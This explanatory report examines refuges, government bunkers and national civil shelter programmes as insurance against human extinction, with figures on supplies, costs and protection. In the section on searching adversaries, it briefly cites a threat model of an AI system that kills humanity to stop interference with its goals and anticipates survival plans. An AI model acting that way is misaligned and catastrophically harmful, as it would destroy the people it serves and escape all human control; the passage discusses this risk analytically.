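# Refuges and bunkers as insurance against human extinction

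## What is a refuge, and what must it do to prevent extinction?

A refuge is a place meant to keep some people alive through a catastrophe that kills almost everyone else, so that the survivors can repopulate the Earth and rebuild. It is a form of insurance, because society pays for it in advance and benefits only if such a catastrophe happens.

A refuge is a protected space meant to save the human species from extinction. Governments, armies and companies have built many protected spaces that look like refuges, and they are easier to tell apart by purpose than by construction. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, notes that people use "bunker" and "shelter" almost interchangeably, though "bunker" more often means a large government structure. A shelter is a public or private space that protects civilians, and a country that builds shelters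 wants to save as many lives as it can. A bunker is a hardened structure, usually underground, that a government or an army builds for its own use. Many bunkers exist for continuity of government, which means the plans and facilities that keep a state's leadership working through an attack. A vault, such as the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway, protects seeds, data or other materials and has no people living in it.

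Who is admitted to a refuge depends on its purpose. Beckstead points out that Mount Weather, an American continuity-of-government bunker, was all-male at first, so officials could have run a country from it without being able to found a population. Jebari (2014) argues more generally in *Existential Risks* that Cold War shelters might be useful in a limited war, but were never explicitly meant to ensure humanity's survival and would do little for it.

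### Why most shelters plan for days or weeks

The main reason is radioactive fallout. A nuclear explosion near the ground sucks up soil and debris, which mix with the radioactive products of the bomb and drift back down as dust, some of it hundreds of kilometres downwind. The dust gives off gamma rays. Thick earth or concrete absorbs most of them, so a fallout shelter puts thick material between people and the dust until the dust becomes less dangerous.

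This happens quickly at first. Fission leaves a mixture of many isotopes, and the short-lived ones produce most of the early radiation and then disappear. Civil-defence planners use a rule of thumb, the 7–10 rule: for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, the dose rate falls about tenfold. (The rule approximates a dose rate proportional to *t* to the power −1.2, and 7 to the power 1.2 is a little over 10.) Take a place where the dose rate one hour after the explosion is 1,000 rads per hour, the rad being a unit of absorbed radiation:

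| Time since the explosion | Dose rate in the open |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 rads per hour |
| 7 hours | 100 rads per hour |
| 49 hours (about two days) | 10 rads per hour |
| 343 hours (about two weeks) | 1 rad per hour |

In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, the astronomer Sagan (1983) put the average lethal dose for healthy adults at about 450 rads with excellent medical care, and at 350 or lower in the conditions that would follow a war. At the starting rate, someone standing in the open would absorb 450 rads in 27 minutes. Two weeks later, they would absorb about 24 rads in a whole day outside. That is still unhealthy, and a person who left the shelter then and stayed outside would absorb roughly 200 rads over the next two weeks, but short trips for water and food become possible. The rule assumes that all the dust has already landed and that no more bombs go off.

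So a shelter with a couple of weeks of supplies protects people from most of the danger of fallout, and extra months of supplies add little protection from it. But Sagan expected the cold and dark after a large nuclear war to ruin harvests for two or more growing seasons in many of the scenarios he considered. The rule fails for fallout dominated by one long-lived isotope. Cobalt-60, the ingredient of a hypothetical "cobalt bomb", has a half-life of 5.26 years, so its radiation would take more than 17 years to fall tenfold. Beckstead found no public record that anyone has built such a weapon.

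### The last one per cent

The usual argument for paying for a refuge that saves only a hundred people out of eight billion goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. EA Forum's *Derek Parfit*, an encyclopaedia-style entry, summarises the comparison at the end of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Everyone agrees that peace is best and the second war is worst. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is larger than the difference between the two wars, because it accounts for nearly all the deaths. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because the first would leave survivors who could have descendants.

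Sagan had quantified this the year before. He assumed that the population stays constant, that people live about 100 years, and that humanity lasts ten million years, which he took as typical for a successful species. On those assumptions, some 500 trillion people are still to come, or 100,000 populations the size of the one in 1983. By this measure, the stakes of extinction are about a million times greater than those of a "modest" nuclear war that kills hundreds of millions.

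This calculation depends on counting people who do not yet exist. *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a study of how the public judges extinction, describes the opposing view that extinction is bad mainly because it kills everyone now alive, and so is only slightly worse than a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. Jebari calls the position that only existing people matter a minority view, and argues that someone unsure which moral theory is right should still give the future some weight. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, counts extinction as a great harm beyond the deaths themselves, but adds two qualifications that Sagan's arithmetic leaves out. Humanity might have been about to end anyway, and within a few million years some other mammal might evolve a society that we would respect.

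The disagreement matters more for refuges than for, say, vaccines. Someone who counts only present lives will see a refuge as an extravagant way to save very few of them. Beckstead accepts that the expected cost per life saved would be unimpressive, but says that the cost "per future generation allowed to exist" could be very low. An argument for refuges therefore needs some version of Parfit's premise. It also depends on there being catastrophes that would kill everyone without a refuge but leave some survivors with one.

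### How the idea developed

Bunkers for leaders have existed for decades, but the literature on refuges meant to save the species is small and fairly recent. In *Reducing the risk of human extinction*, Matheny (2007) argued that even very improbable extinction events may be worth preventing, and said he knew of no self-sufficient, remote and permanently occupied refuge anywhere. He drew on a draft chapter by Hanson, who imagined secret, well-stocked rooms deep in a mine. Hanson suggested that real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers might live there, because a hundred survivors could not run an industrial economy.

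Jebari went further and proposed underground refuges that are always occupied, because if people entered only after a crisis began, someone infected but without symptoms could bring the disease in. He also wanted refuges to protect against unforeseen catastrophes, on the engineering principle that a safety barrier can work even when nobody knows in advance what will go wrong. Beckstead then reviewed all three proposals and was doubtful. He thought it unlikely that people in refuges would be the sole survivors of any of the catastrophes usually listed, and guessed that ordinary work on biosecurity, nuclear security and food supply would do more good. In the same year, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) were more hopeful in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*. They set a demanding standard, surface independence, which means that a refuge can run without air, food, power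 or supplies from the Earth's surface.

### The last of three layers

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to begin. Response stops a catastrophe that has begun from becoming global. Resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone or leaving survivors who can never recover. Refuges belong to resilience, since they do nothing to stop a catastrophe from starting or spreading. Resilience also comes from people living scattered over the planet, some of them cut off from outside contact for months or with several years of stored food.

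To cause extinction, a threat must get past all three layers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write its probability as

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that the catastrophe starts, *g* the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe then finishes everyone. Some invented numbers show how this works. If a certain kind of pandemic has a one in ten chance of starting this century, a one in five chance of going global once it starts, and a one in a hundred chance of killing the last survivors once it is global, the probability of extinction is 1 in 5,000. A set of refuges that halved *e* would bring it down to 1 in 10,000. Halving *c* or *g* would do exactly the same.

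It is therefore useful to compare how many times a given sum of money could halve each factor. A large asteroid has no small early stage to contain, so *g* is close to 1 and the money should go to deflecting asteroids and to resilience. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending on all three layers if the budget is big enough, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out.

The formula counts only extinction, though, so it somewhat overstates the value of refuges relative to prevention. Halving *c* also halves the chance that billions of people die in a catastrophe that humanity survives. A refuge that halves *e* saves the people inside it and whatever future they make possible. Someone who cares about both present and future people therefore has a reason to prefer prevention when the two cost the same.

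### Beckstead's three conditions

Beckstead describes building a refuge as a bet on three things at once:

1. A global catastrophe happens.
2. The people in the refuge survive it.
3. Those people then have advantages that let them help civilisation recover when survivors outside could not have done so alone.

If any of the three fails, he says, the distinctive case for the refuge fails too. The conditions apply equally to a converted army bunker and a purpose-built habitat.

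On the first condition, *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the literature, finds that the likelihood of extinction is extremely low for natural threats and much more uncertain for man-made ones. The second condition is partly an engineering problem, and promotional material for shelters tends to focus on it. The third is easy to overlook. Even a refuge that protects its occupants perfectly does nothing to prevent extinction if enough other people also survive and can rebuild.

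Other people would probably survive. American nuclear submarines carry crews of more than a hundred and can stay under water for more than 90 days. The advocacy group Survival International estimates that there are over a hundred largely uncontacted peoples, most of whom would barely notice the loss of global trade. Beckstead treats these groups as unintentional refuges, so a new refuge has to add something to what they already provide. It does this most clearly in the sole-survivor case, a catastrophe in which only the people inside refuges live. A weaker contribution would be to manage a recovery that scattered survivors outside could not. They might have far more food and skill in total, but a refuge would have food, tools and trained people in one place, under one organisation.

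How often would a catastrophe land in the narrow band where a refuge tips the balance? Hanson has a model for this. Let *S* be the severity of a disaster, expressed as the number of people it would kill if there were no limit on how many could die, and let *T* be the world's population. In one version everybody is equally vulnerable, so the disaster kills *S* people until *S* reaches *T*, and then it kills everyone. Hardly any disaster leaves a few dozen people alive, and there is little point in preparing for one that does. In the other version people differ a lot in their ability to resist, because of distance, stockpiles, health and so on, and the number of deaths *D* follows

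1/*D* = 1/*S* + 1/*T*

Now a disaster with *S* equal to *T* kills half of humanity, one ten times as severe leaves about 9% alive, and one a hundred times as severe leaves about 1%. Because the number of survivors falls gradually as severity increases, it can end up just above or just below the minimum humanity needs, which Hanson assumes is a hundred people living near one another.

The two versions give very different risks. Using a curve fitted to deaths in past wars, Hanson estimates a roughly one in a thousand chance per year of a disaster that kills everyone in the first version. In the second, the yearly chance that fewer than a hundred people remain after the disaster and the social collapse that follows is one in 500,000. Neither number deserves much trust, because the wars behind the curve never came near killing most of humanity, and Hanson calls the analysis crude. Even so, the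 risk does depend on how much resistance varies between people. A refuge makes a few people far more resistant than everybody else, which helps only against disasters where resistance makes a difference.

### Blind catastrophes and searching adversaries

Whether resistance makes a difference depends partly on whether anything is looking for the survivors. A blind catastrophe does not search for people or adapt to their defences. An asteroid impact is the standard example. Its dust may darken the whole sky, but a sealed door and enough stored food work equally well whether or not their location is secret. A searching adversary is a human or artificial agent that tries to find and kill the survivors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of an AI system that wipes out humanity to stop people from interfering with its objectives. They call this an "agency risk" and note that such an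 agent can anticipate survival plans and respond to them.

A pathogen does not seek out victims, so a community that never meets an infected person stays healthy. But Beckstead imagines someone bent on killing all of humanity who sprays an engineered pathogen from aircraft over isolated peoples, and remoteness would not protect them from that. He thinks refuges would be of limited use against AI or alien invasion, because such powerful hostile forces could easily destroy any survivors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues are less dismissive, and mention that Jebari's permanently occupied refuges might help against a hostile agent of this kind as well as against disease.

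## How long could government bunkers keep their occupants alive?

Cold War governments stocked the bunkers described here with one to three months of supplies, enough to outlast the worst of the fallout but not a failed harvest.

### Why a month or two was enough

In WNYC's *In The Event Of Attack, Here's How The Government Plans*, Garrett Graff, a historian who has written a book about American continuity-of-government plans, says planners had to decide whether to save the presidency, all three branches of government, or even the historical objects that Americans share. Each of these choices assumes that a country still exists outside the bunker. Nick McCamley, who wrote *Cold War Secret Nuclear Bunkers*, says the British government expected most of the population to die in a nuclear war but a substantial part to survive. Officials would leave the bunker to govern those survivors, and could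 hope to share whatever food and fuel remained.

Planners therefore based the length of the stay on fallout. Canadian planners chose 30 days because they believed the fallout would have settled by then, according to the Diefenbunker Museum's *Can the Diefenbunker be used as an emergency shelter today?* (2026). Much of a military command post's work would have been over even sooner, within hours of the first launch. The crew inside Cheyenne Mountain, in Colorado, for example, collected data from satellites and ground sensors and passed warnings to the commanders who would decide how to respond.

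### Three bunkers in figures

Between the late 1950s and 1962, the US government built a bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia, using the construction of a new hotel wing as cover. Paul Fritz Bugas, who ran the site from 1970 until it closed, describes it in PBS's *Interview with Paul Fritz Bugas*. The bunker had 18 dormitories with 60 beds each (1,080 in total), a clinic with an operating room, and meeting halls for the House and the Senate. Three tanks held a total of 75,000 gallons of water, and another three held 42,000 gallons of diesel, enough for 40 to 45 days.

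The size of the food supply is less certain. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Greenbrier Bunker* (2018) puts it at 60 days for 1,000 people, and American Heritage's *Mr. Smith Goes Underground* (2026) also gives 60 days. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) gives up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with six weeks of fuel. The museum also puts the bunker 720 feet underground, probably by mistake. West Virginia Tourism describes it as running 720 feet into the hillside, and the Federation of American Scientists puts it only 20 feet below ground, behind concrete walls two feet thick.

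Canada's equivalent, at Carp, 30 kilometres west of Ottawa, is nicknamed the Diefenbunker after John Diefenbaker, the prime minister who commissioned it in 1959. It has four storeys, reaches 75 feet below ground, and had to house 535 officials for 30 days, according to the Diefenbunker Museum's *Diefenbunker history*. They would have eaten fresh food for a week and military rations for the other three. The official cost was $20 million, but Kenter's *Diefenbunker construction was design-build forerunner* reports that the cabinet knew the true figure was $33 million, including a smaller transmitter bunker at Perth. Canada's Historic Places, the official heritage register, lists office, meeting and sleeping space for only 400 people, so some of the 535 might have had to sleep in shifts.

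Cheyenne Mountain, an American military complex, houses part of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks. NORAD's *Cheyenne Mountain Complex* (2013) lists 15 buildings in a 5.1-acre excavation and a construction cost of $142.4 million. The buildings stand on more than 1,300 steel springs, so they can move independently of the rock if a bomb shakes it. Chavana's *Airmen operate America's fortress* gives a staff of more than 500. The only figure here for how long the complex's stores would last is 30 days. It comes from the Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Cheyenne Mountain Air Force Station (NORAD), Colorado*, which is not an official source.

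| | Greenbrier | Diefenbunker | Cheyenne Mountain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In service | 1962–1992 | 1962–1994 | since 1966 (official) |
| Cover | about 20 ft below ground | 75 ft at the deepest point | about 2,000 ft of granite (official) |
| People | 1,080 beds | 535 | over 500 staff (official) |
| Food or supplies | 60 days for 1,000 people | 30 days | 30 days |
| Generators | three of 675 kW | four, 750 kW in all | six of about 1,750 kW (official) |
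| Diesel | 42,000 gallons, 40–45 days | 60,000 gallons, 30 days | 500,000 gallons (weakly sourced) |
| Water | outside well, 75,000 gallons stored | wells on site | springs inside, 1.5 million gallons stored |
| Construction cost | $14 million (official) | $20 million (official) | $142.4 million (official) |

Bugas, a government employee who ran the Greenbrier but was speaking after it had closed, is the source for its beds, power, fuel and water. The museum that now owns the Diefenbunker is the source for its capacity and food, and Kenter is the source for its generators and fuel.

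Construction cost about $13,000 per bed at the Greenbrier, 37,000 Canadian dollars per person at the Diefenbunker (using the official cost), and roughly $285,000 for each of 500 staff at Cheyenne Mountain. These figures exclude decades of maintenance and are in 1960s prices. Consumer prices have risen more than tenfold since then.

Other bunkers are harder to compare. The US government classifies much of the information about Mount Weather in Virginia and Raven Rock in Pennsylvania, and Beckstead cites a report that even members of Congress could not get the full details of the continuity plan. McCamley says that Britain's bunkers, including Burlington, the government's reserve headquarters at Corsham in Wiltshire, held three months of food at their peak.

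### What would have run out first

Diesel would probably have run out first at the Greenbrier. Its tanks were sized for use of about 1,000 gallons a day, so a year underground would have taken some 360,000 gallons, more than eight times what they held. The Diefenbunker's allowance was 2,000 gallons a day, or 730,000 a year. Both sites normally took electricity from outside, but that supply might have failed after a nuclear war.

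The figure of 500,000 gallons of fuel for Cheyenne Mountain comes from Military Wiki, which anyone can edit. If it is right, and a generator gets a typical 14 kilowatt-hours from a gallon, the fuel would run all six generators at full output for about four weeks, or one generator for five or six months. How long the fuel lasts therefore depends heavily on how much equipment the crew is willing to switch off.

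Fuel matters so much because the air supply depends on it. Once the Greenbrier's doors closed, the air inside would have lasted 72 hours. After that, fans would have had to pull in outside air through filters that trap radioactive dust, germs and chemical agents. Filters clog or become saturated, so people could have stayed only as long as the spare filters lasted. Diesel engines also need air. None of the three bunkers had surface independence for more than a few days.

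Heat is a less obvious limit. Nearly all the electricity used underground ends up as heat, and people's bodies add more. The Greenbrier had two large chillers to remove it, but a chiller only moves heat somewhere else. Wikipedia's *Cheyenne Mountain Complex* describes a 4.5-million-gallon reservoir that serves as a heat sink, separate from the 1.5 million gallons of stored water. Together they make up the six million gallons that the Center for Land Use Interpretation reports. If one generator ran at full output and all of its electricity ended up as heat in that reservoir, the water would warm by 20 °C in a little over nine days. Using less power or drawing cool water from the mountain's springs could extend this, but a crew that closed itself off completely would have a heat problem long before it ran short of food.

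Water was less of a worry at Cheyenne Mountain, where the springs produce more than the base needs. The Greenbrier's supply came from a well three-quarters of a mile away. If an attack had cut it off, the bunker's tanks would have given each of the 1,080 occupants a little over a gallon a day for 60 days, which is enough for drinking and cooking but leaves little for washing. Bunkers also depended on the surface to dispose of sewage. The Diefenbunker, for example, sent its waste to lagoons outside the building.

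Nobody tested the Greenbrier bunker for anything close to its planned 60-day stay. In winter, when the hotel was quiet, Bugas would seal about 150 people inside for 12 to 16 hours, at most about one per cent of that time. Longer rehearsals would have disrupted the hotel and made people suspicious.

### Getting the right people inside

The Greenbrier's staff needed four to eight hours to prepare the bunker, and Washington was five hours away by car or one by air. Those times were reasonable when the threat was bombers coming over the Arctic. Ted Gup, the journalist who exposed the bunker in 1992, argued that missiles had made it obsolete by cutting the warning to minutes. Bugas disagreed because he expected international tension to build over days or weeks, giving Congress time to leave.

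Gup had another objection, which applies even if Bugas is right about the timing. He said that if Congress had left Washington during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Soviet Union might have thought the United States was about to strike, and attacked first. Any refuge that people enter only in a crisis carries this risk if an enemy can see them going.

It is also unclear whether the politicians would have gone. Tip O'Neill, a former Speaker of the House, said he "kind of lost interest" when he learned that his wife could not come. The Diefenbunker also excluded spouses, and Diefenbaker is said to have vowed never to go there without his wife, according to Legion Magazine. Bugas maintains that the Greenbrier's planners later made room for 1,400 spouses and children in an adjoining area.

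Without those families, the Greenbrier would have had much the same problem as the all-male Mount Weather. Congress was overwhelmingly male in the early 1960s, and Bugas says the planners assumed most members were older and had grown-up children.

### Why accuracy beat concrete

The Diefenbunker's engineers designed it to withstand a five-megaton explosion 1.8 kilometres away. It would not have survived a direct hit, so its occupants would have depended on the enemy either not knowing its location or missing it.

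Missing became much less likely as missiles improved. For a given blast pressure, the distance at which a bomb produces it grows only with the cube root of the bomb's energy:

*distance* ∝ *yield*^(1/3)

Halving a bomb's miss distance helps the attacker as much as making the bomb eight times more powerful. According to Kenter, a five-megaton bomb produces a pressure of about 100 pounds per square inch at 1.8 kilometres. A 500-kiloton weapon, with a tenth of the energy, produces the same pressure at about 840 metres. An attacker whose missiles reliably land within a few hundred metres of their target doesn't need enormous bombs. Even conventional weapons may now be enough to destroy a shallow bunker. The Diefenbunker Museum says an American bomb can go through up to 200 feet of soil and concrete before it explodes.

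Far more rock protects a bunker better, but sources disagree about how much. Roughton writes in the official feature *Beyond the Blast Doors* that the military built Cheyenne Mountain to withstand a direct nuclear attack. The Center for Land Use Interpretation reports that the military accepts the bunker could not survive a direct hit from one of the military's own missiles. Both may be true, since engineers designed the bunker around 1960 and weapons have changed since then.

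### What governments kept, sold and are building now

Congress gave up the Greenbrier within days of Gup's article. Richard Gephardt, the House majority leader, called it "a relic of the Cold War" and said it should probably be mothballed (Associated Press, 1992). Canada closed the Diefenbunker two years later. McCamley says Britain sold off its bunkers between 1998 and 2004, and he believes it now relies on dispersed, mobile communication centres. These would be harder to hit than one large headquarters, but nobody could live in them for months.

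The United States kept more bunkers, including Cheyenne Mountain, which became an alternate command centre in 2008 when NORAD moved its daily operations to a nearby base. Its big doors last closed for a real emergency on 11 September 2001, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Russia began a very large underground complex at Yamantau Mountain in the late 1970s, and China is thought to be building a new command complex near Beijing.

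The best-documented new project is in Washington. In October 2025 the Trump administration began demolishing the East Wing of the White House to make room for a ballroom. The Presidential Emergency Operations Center, which began as a bomb shelter for Franklin Roosevelt in 1942, was underneath. KIOS's *Trump's ballroom fight sheds new light on an underground White House bunker* (2026) relays a CNN report that the renovation had dismantled the center. Around the same time, President Trump said the military was building "a big complex" under the ballroom, with bomb shelters, a hospital, secure air handling and defences against biological attack.

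A lawsuit by a historic preservation group then made public more than governments usually reveal. RadarOnline's *Trump's $400Million White House 'Ballroom' Is Really a Nuclear-Ready Fortress* (2026), a tabloid report on a government filing to the Supreme Court, describes a structure that goes down five storeys and serves partly as a "safe room" for the presidency. On 31 August the court let construction continue without deciding whether the project is legal. Construction is due to finish in August 2028, according to court documents cited in the Associated Press' *Supreme Court lets White House continue construction on Trump's $400 million ballroom*.

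The filings also suggest a different purpose for the bunker. Graff told WTOP News, in *Beneath Trump's ballroom legal case* (2026), that the old centre was always for short-term use, because the aim was to move the president away from where everyone knows he is. Army secretary Dan Driscoll argued the opposite in a court declaration, calling reliance on evacuation "tactically flawed" and saying he wanted secure command from the White House itself, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Ballroom Fight Lifts Lid on Plans to Protect President*. Staying at the White House deals with the shortage of warning time but leaves the president in a well-known location.

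Driscoll was also arguing for construction to continue, so his declaration may overstate the need. The Washington Post's *Secret White House bunker undercuts Trump's ballroom lawsuit, ex-officials say* (2026) reports that the White House already has a nuclear-proof facility deep underground, which the government built in secret after the September 2001 attacks. Officials have so far described mostly protection against drones, bombs and contaminated air. Those features would help a president survive an attack, but we can infer little from them about how many months anyone could stay.

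### Could these bunkers have prevented extinction?

Government bunkers probably would not have saved their occupants, even if everyone had reached them in time, because the occupants needed a habitable country to return to. If a war had ruined two or more growing seasons, as Sagan feared, they would have come out with no food left and no harvest coming.

A smaller group could have held out much longer. The Greenbrier had 60,000 daily rations, enough to feed a hundred people, Hanson's assumed minimum, for 20 months. The diesel would not have stretched nearly as well, because the group could close most of the dormitories but would still need fans, pumps and some cooling.

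The plan to admit families would have done the most to improve the Greenbrier as a refuge, although nobody proposed it for that purpose. It would have brought in women and children, but 2,480 people would have finished the same 60,000 rations in 24 days. The planners would have had to buy more food, which was one of the easier problems to solve.

In a pandemic, infected people could have brought the disease into the bunkers despite the filters. Jebari wanted refuges to be permanently occupied to avoid this weakness. The Greenbrier's 12 to 15 permanent employees lived in nearby towns, and Congress would have arrived from all over Washington. Around a hundred people kept the Diefenbunker running day and night, but continuous occupation protects against disease only if the occupants are also isolated. Beckstead notes that the managers of American bunkers have begun to consider pandemic influenza,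 but keeping essential officials at work through an outbreak is much easier than keeping out everyone who is infected.

Of the three, Cheyenne Mountain would be the best to convert into a refuge. It has its own water and far more rock overhead than the others, and a few years of food for a hundred men and women would cost little compared with the excavation. The occupants would have to live there all the time, with nobody coming in from outside, and they would still need a source of power that did not run out within months. Roughton also notes that the mountain would be among an enemy's first targets.

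## What do the shelter programmes of Switzerland, Finland and other countries provide?

Switzerland offers its whole population a protected place underground, as Canada and the United States did for their officials. According to *Konzept Schutzbauten* (2023), by the Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS), about 370,000 shelters had room for 9.3 million people in 2022, when the country had 8.7 million residents. National coverage was therefore 107%, but five cantons were below 100%, the lowest at 84%. Coverage was 114% in 2006, according to Swissinfo. The Swiss have added some 700,000 places since then, but the population has grown faster.

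A Swiss federal law of October 1963 required every new dwelling to include a shelter, and owners who didn't build one had to pay towards a public one, according to Swissinfo. Today builders must provide shelters mainly where a municipality has too few places, and other builders pay a fee. Most shelters are basement rooms for five to fifty people in houses and blocks of flats. Larger public ones, often under schools, can hold over a thousand.

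### Inside a Swiss shelter

The official Swiss brochure, BABS's *Der Schutzraum*, lists a minimum of one square metre of floor and 2.5 cubic metres of volume per person. Shelters have one dry toilet for every 30 places. An emergency exit runs up the outside of the building or, in taller buildings, through a tunnel that comes out beyond the likely rubble. Shelters for more than 50 people also have an airlock.

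The reinforced concrete shell has to withstand an overpressure of 1 bar (14.5 pounds per square inch), or ten tonnes on every square metre. This is about a seventh of the pressure that the Diefenbunker's engineers planned for. It is enough to hold up a collapsed building, and BABS rates the protection against near misses as very high, but a direct hit from a conventional weapon would probably get through.

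Some older accounts wrongly claim that a Swiss shelter must survive a 12-megaton explosion 700 metres away. By the cube-root rule, a bomb of that size would produce 100 pounds per square inch even 2.4 kilometres away. A yield of 12 kilotons, a little less than that of the Hiroshima bomb, would fit the standard much better, so someone may have confused the units.

Outside air comes in through a blast valve and a coarse filter, and occupants can also route it through a gas filter to protect against chemical, biological or radioactive contamination. A fan keeps the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so air leaks out through any cracks rather than in. The fan has an electric motor and a hand crank. The crank is an advantage over the Greenbrier, where the air supply would have stopped when the diesel ran out.

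But the shelter needs that outside air within hours, whereas the Greenbrier could have stayed closed for 72 hours. A resting adult breathes out roughly 20 litres of carbon dioxide an hour. Without ventilation, one person in 2.5 cubic metres would raise the concentration in under four hours to 3%, a level that can cause headaches and laboured breathing.

### Days, not months

People could technically stay in a shelter for weeks, according to BABS's *Shelters for the population*, but current plans assume repeated stays of a few hours to a few days. BABS's *Dachstrategie Schutzbauten* (2025), the national strategy for protective structures, says that an extreme threat could make weeks or months in a shelter advisable, but still assumes that people would go in only when the danger was acute.

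Under official guidance, people have to bring their own food to Swiss shelters. The only equipment the law requires is bunk beds and dry toilets. The government advises every household to keep a week's food and nine litres of water per person, which is about three days' drinking water. Nobody may cook on a gas or alcohol stove inside, because of the fire risk and the oxygen it would use. Older accounts contradict this guidance by claiming that the government keeps 4.5 months of food in communal shelters. That figure probably refers to Switzerland's national reserves of fuel and staple foods, which companies hold in ordinary tanks and warehouses.

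Even the earlier plans seem to have covered a much shorter period than that. Schelbert, a speaker in WNYC's *Switzerland is a neutral nation but has more nuclear bunkers than any country in the world*, says food, water and power would all have run out after two weeks.

Getting a shelter ready also takes time. The journalist Auf der Maur notes in *Shelters* (2022) that the Swiss use these rooms as wine cellars, hobby rooms and storage. Owners have up to five days to clear them out, check the ventilation and put up the beds. Some shelters built before 1987 have no beds or toilets. BABS explains that after the Cold War officials expected several years' warning of any conflict, so they let the owners of these shelters wait for a government order before buying beds and toilets.

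### What a place costs, and how long it lasts

The best figure for shelter costs comes from *Änderung der Zivilschutzverordnung (Schutzbauten)* (2025), the explanatory report by the Swiss defence department (VBS) on rules that took effect on 1 January 2026. Independent engineers calculated that shelters with 25 to 200 places cost on average 1,400 Swiss francs more per place than ordinary cellars of the same size. The fee for not building a shelter is now the same amount, up from a range of 400 to 800 francs. The homeowners' association had asked for a fee of 465 to 930 francs.

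At 1,400 francs each, 9.3 million places would cost about 13 billion francs to build today. This leaves out the cost of the cellar itself, so a free-standing refuge would be far more expensive. Still, the price per place is very low compared with the Greenbrier, where a bed cost about $13,000 before adjusting for inflation. The Swiss also spread their spending over decades. According to a 1984 communiqué cited by Swissinfo, they spent half a billion francs a year, or nearly 80 francs per resident.

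Upkeep is the less visible cost. The concrete should last 80 to 100 years, but most other parts, including fans, gas filters and rubber seals, last about 40. Inspectors can't simply test these parts. A sealed gas filter, for example, looks the same whether or not it works. The Swiss defence department (VBS) concedes that the government has no reliable figures on the age and condition of the shelters.

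In the preface to the Bundesamt für Zivilschutz's *Technische Weisungen für den Pflichtschutzraumbau* (1984), a set of technical directives for shelter builders, the civil defence director wrote that Switzerland had already built more than 150,000 shelters to the previous edition. All of these are now more than 40 years old. If most are still in use, they make up around four in ten of today's shelters, and the filters in any that have not been refitted may no longer give protection.

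The new rules require owners to replace these parts within five years of an inspection that finds them too old. Inspections happen every ten years, so the work could take until about 2040. At the end of 2022, cantons had 880 million francs in fees to pay for it, or about 95 francs per place. Several cantons doubt that this will be enough, and VBS says that many of them charged less than they could have and spent some of the money on other things. BABS's *Umsetzung Konzept Schutzbauten* (2025) adds that cantons will have to cover any shortfall from their ordinary budgets. The same reform includes 220 million francs of federal money, but this is for command posts and civil-defence facilities, not the population's shelters.

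The war in Ukraine has shown that people keep commuting between missile attacks, and 29% of Swiss residents work outside their home municipality. BABS therefore also wants shelters in places people could reach quickly, such as stations, garages and tunnels. These extra shelters would have no filters and would protect only against conventional weapons.

### Sonnenberg

The most ambitious Swiss shelter was the Sonnenberg motorway tunnel in Lucerne, which opened in 1976 and has two parallel tubes about 1,550 metres long. The authorities planned to close it to traffic in a war, seal the ends with concrete doors weighing about 350 tonnes each, and house 20,000 people on the roadway, or six to seven people per metre of each tube. A seven-storey structure between the tubes contained a command post, an emergency hospital and the ventilation plant.

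In 1987 civil-defence crews spent several days trying to convert the tunnel into a shelter, in an exercise called *Ameise* ("Ant"). Bringing in the bunks and other equipment by hand was slow, and one of the four large doors would not close properly. In an attack, that door would have left a tube meant for 10,000 people open to blast and fallout, whereas a faulty door in a basement shelter endangers a few families.

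The exercise tested only the conversion. The 20,000 residents never moved in, so nobody learned whether they could have got through the entrances in time, or whether the toilets, ventilation and public order would have held up. The authorities gave up the plan to use the road tubes in 2006 and kept about 2,000 places in the structure between them. Sonnenberg illustrates the risk of saving money by building one enormous refuge, which is very hard to rehearse at full capacity and can be largely disabled by a single fault.

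### Finland, Sweden and the countries that stopped building

Finland has come closest to matching the Swiss. A government count in 2023 found about 50,500 shelters with room for 4.8 million of its 5.5 million people, according to Proto Thema's *Finland counted its bomb shelters and found 50,500 of them* (2023). The European Commission's *Finland* still gives a lower figure of 45,000 shelters for 3.6 million people. According to the City of Kerava's *Self-preparedness*, buildings with a floor area of at least 1,200 square metres must have a shelter, and people without access to one would take cover at home. Many shelters have a second use in peacetime, and some of the big public ones in Helsinki are swimming pools, sports halls and car parks.

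Finnish law gives owners 72 hours to make a shelter usable. The 2023 study found that 91% of shelters could withstand conventional weapons and 83% could also protect people from gas or radiation. A small number could not have met the deadline, in one case because a sewer valve would take too long to repair. IEU Monitoring reports that the study used the records of 245 inspections, about one for every 200 shelters, so the percentages may be imprecise.

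| | Shelters | Places | Share of residents | Time allowed to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 370,000 | 9.3 million | 107% | 5 days |
| Finland | 50,500 | 4.8 million | about 87% | 72 hours |
| Sweden | 64,000 | 7 million | about two-thirds | 2 days |

According to *Good to know about civil defence shelters*, from Sweden's civil defence agency MCF, people should be able to stay in a shelter for at least three days in a row if it isn't overcrowded, but they have to bring their own food. The two-day deadline for preparing shelters applies once the government raises the state of alert (Krisinformation.se, *Civil defence shelter*). Sweden once had shelter places for 81% of its people, compared with 70% in Finland, but it stopped building shelters in the early 2000s, while Finland kept its requirement to build them.

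Norway stopped requiring shelters in new buildings in 1998 and has places for a little under half its population. In 2025 its government proposed restoring the requirement for large new buildings. Poland's Supreme Audit Office reported in 2024 that the country's shelters had room for fewer than 4% of residents. A law that came into force in 2025 requires protected space in many new Polish buildings.

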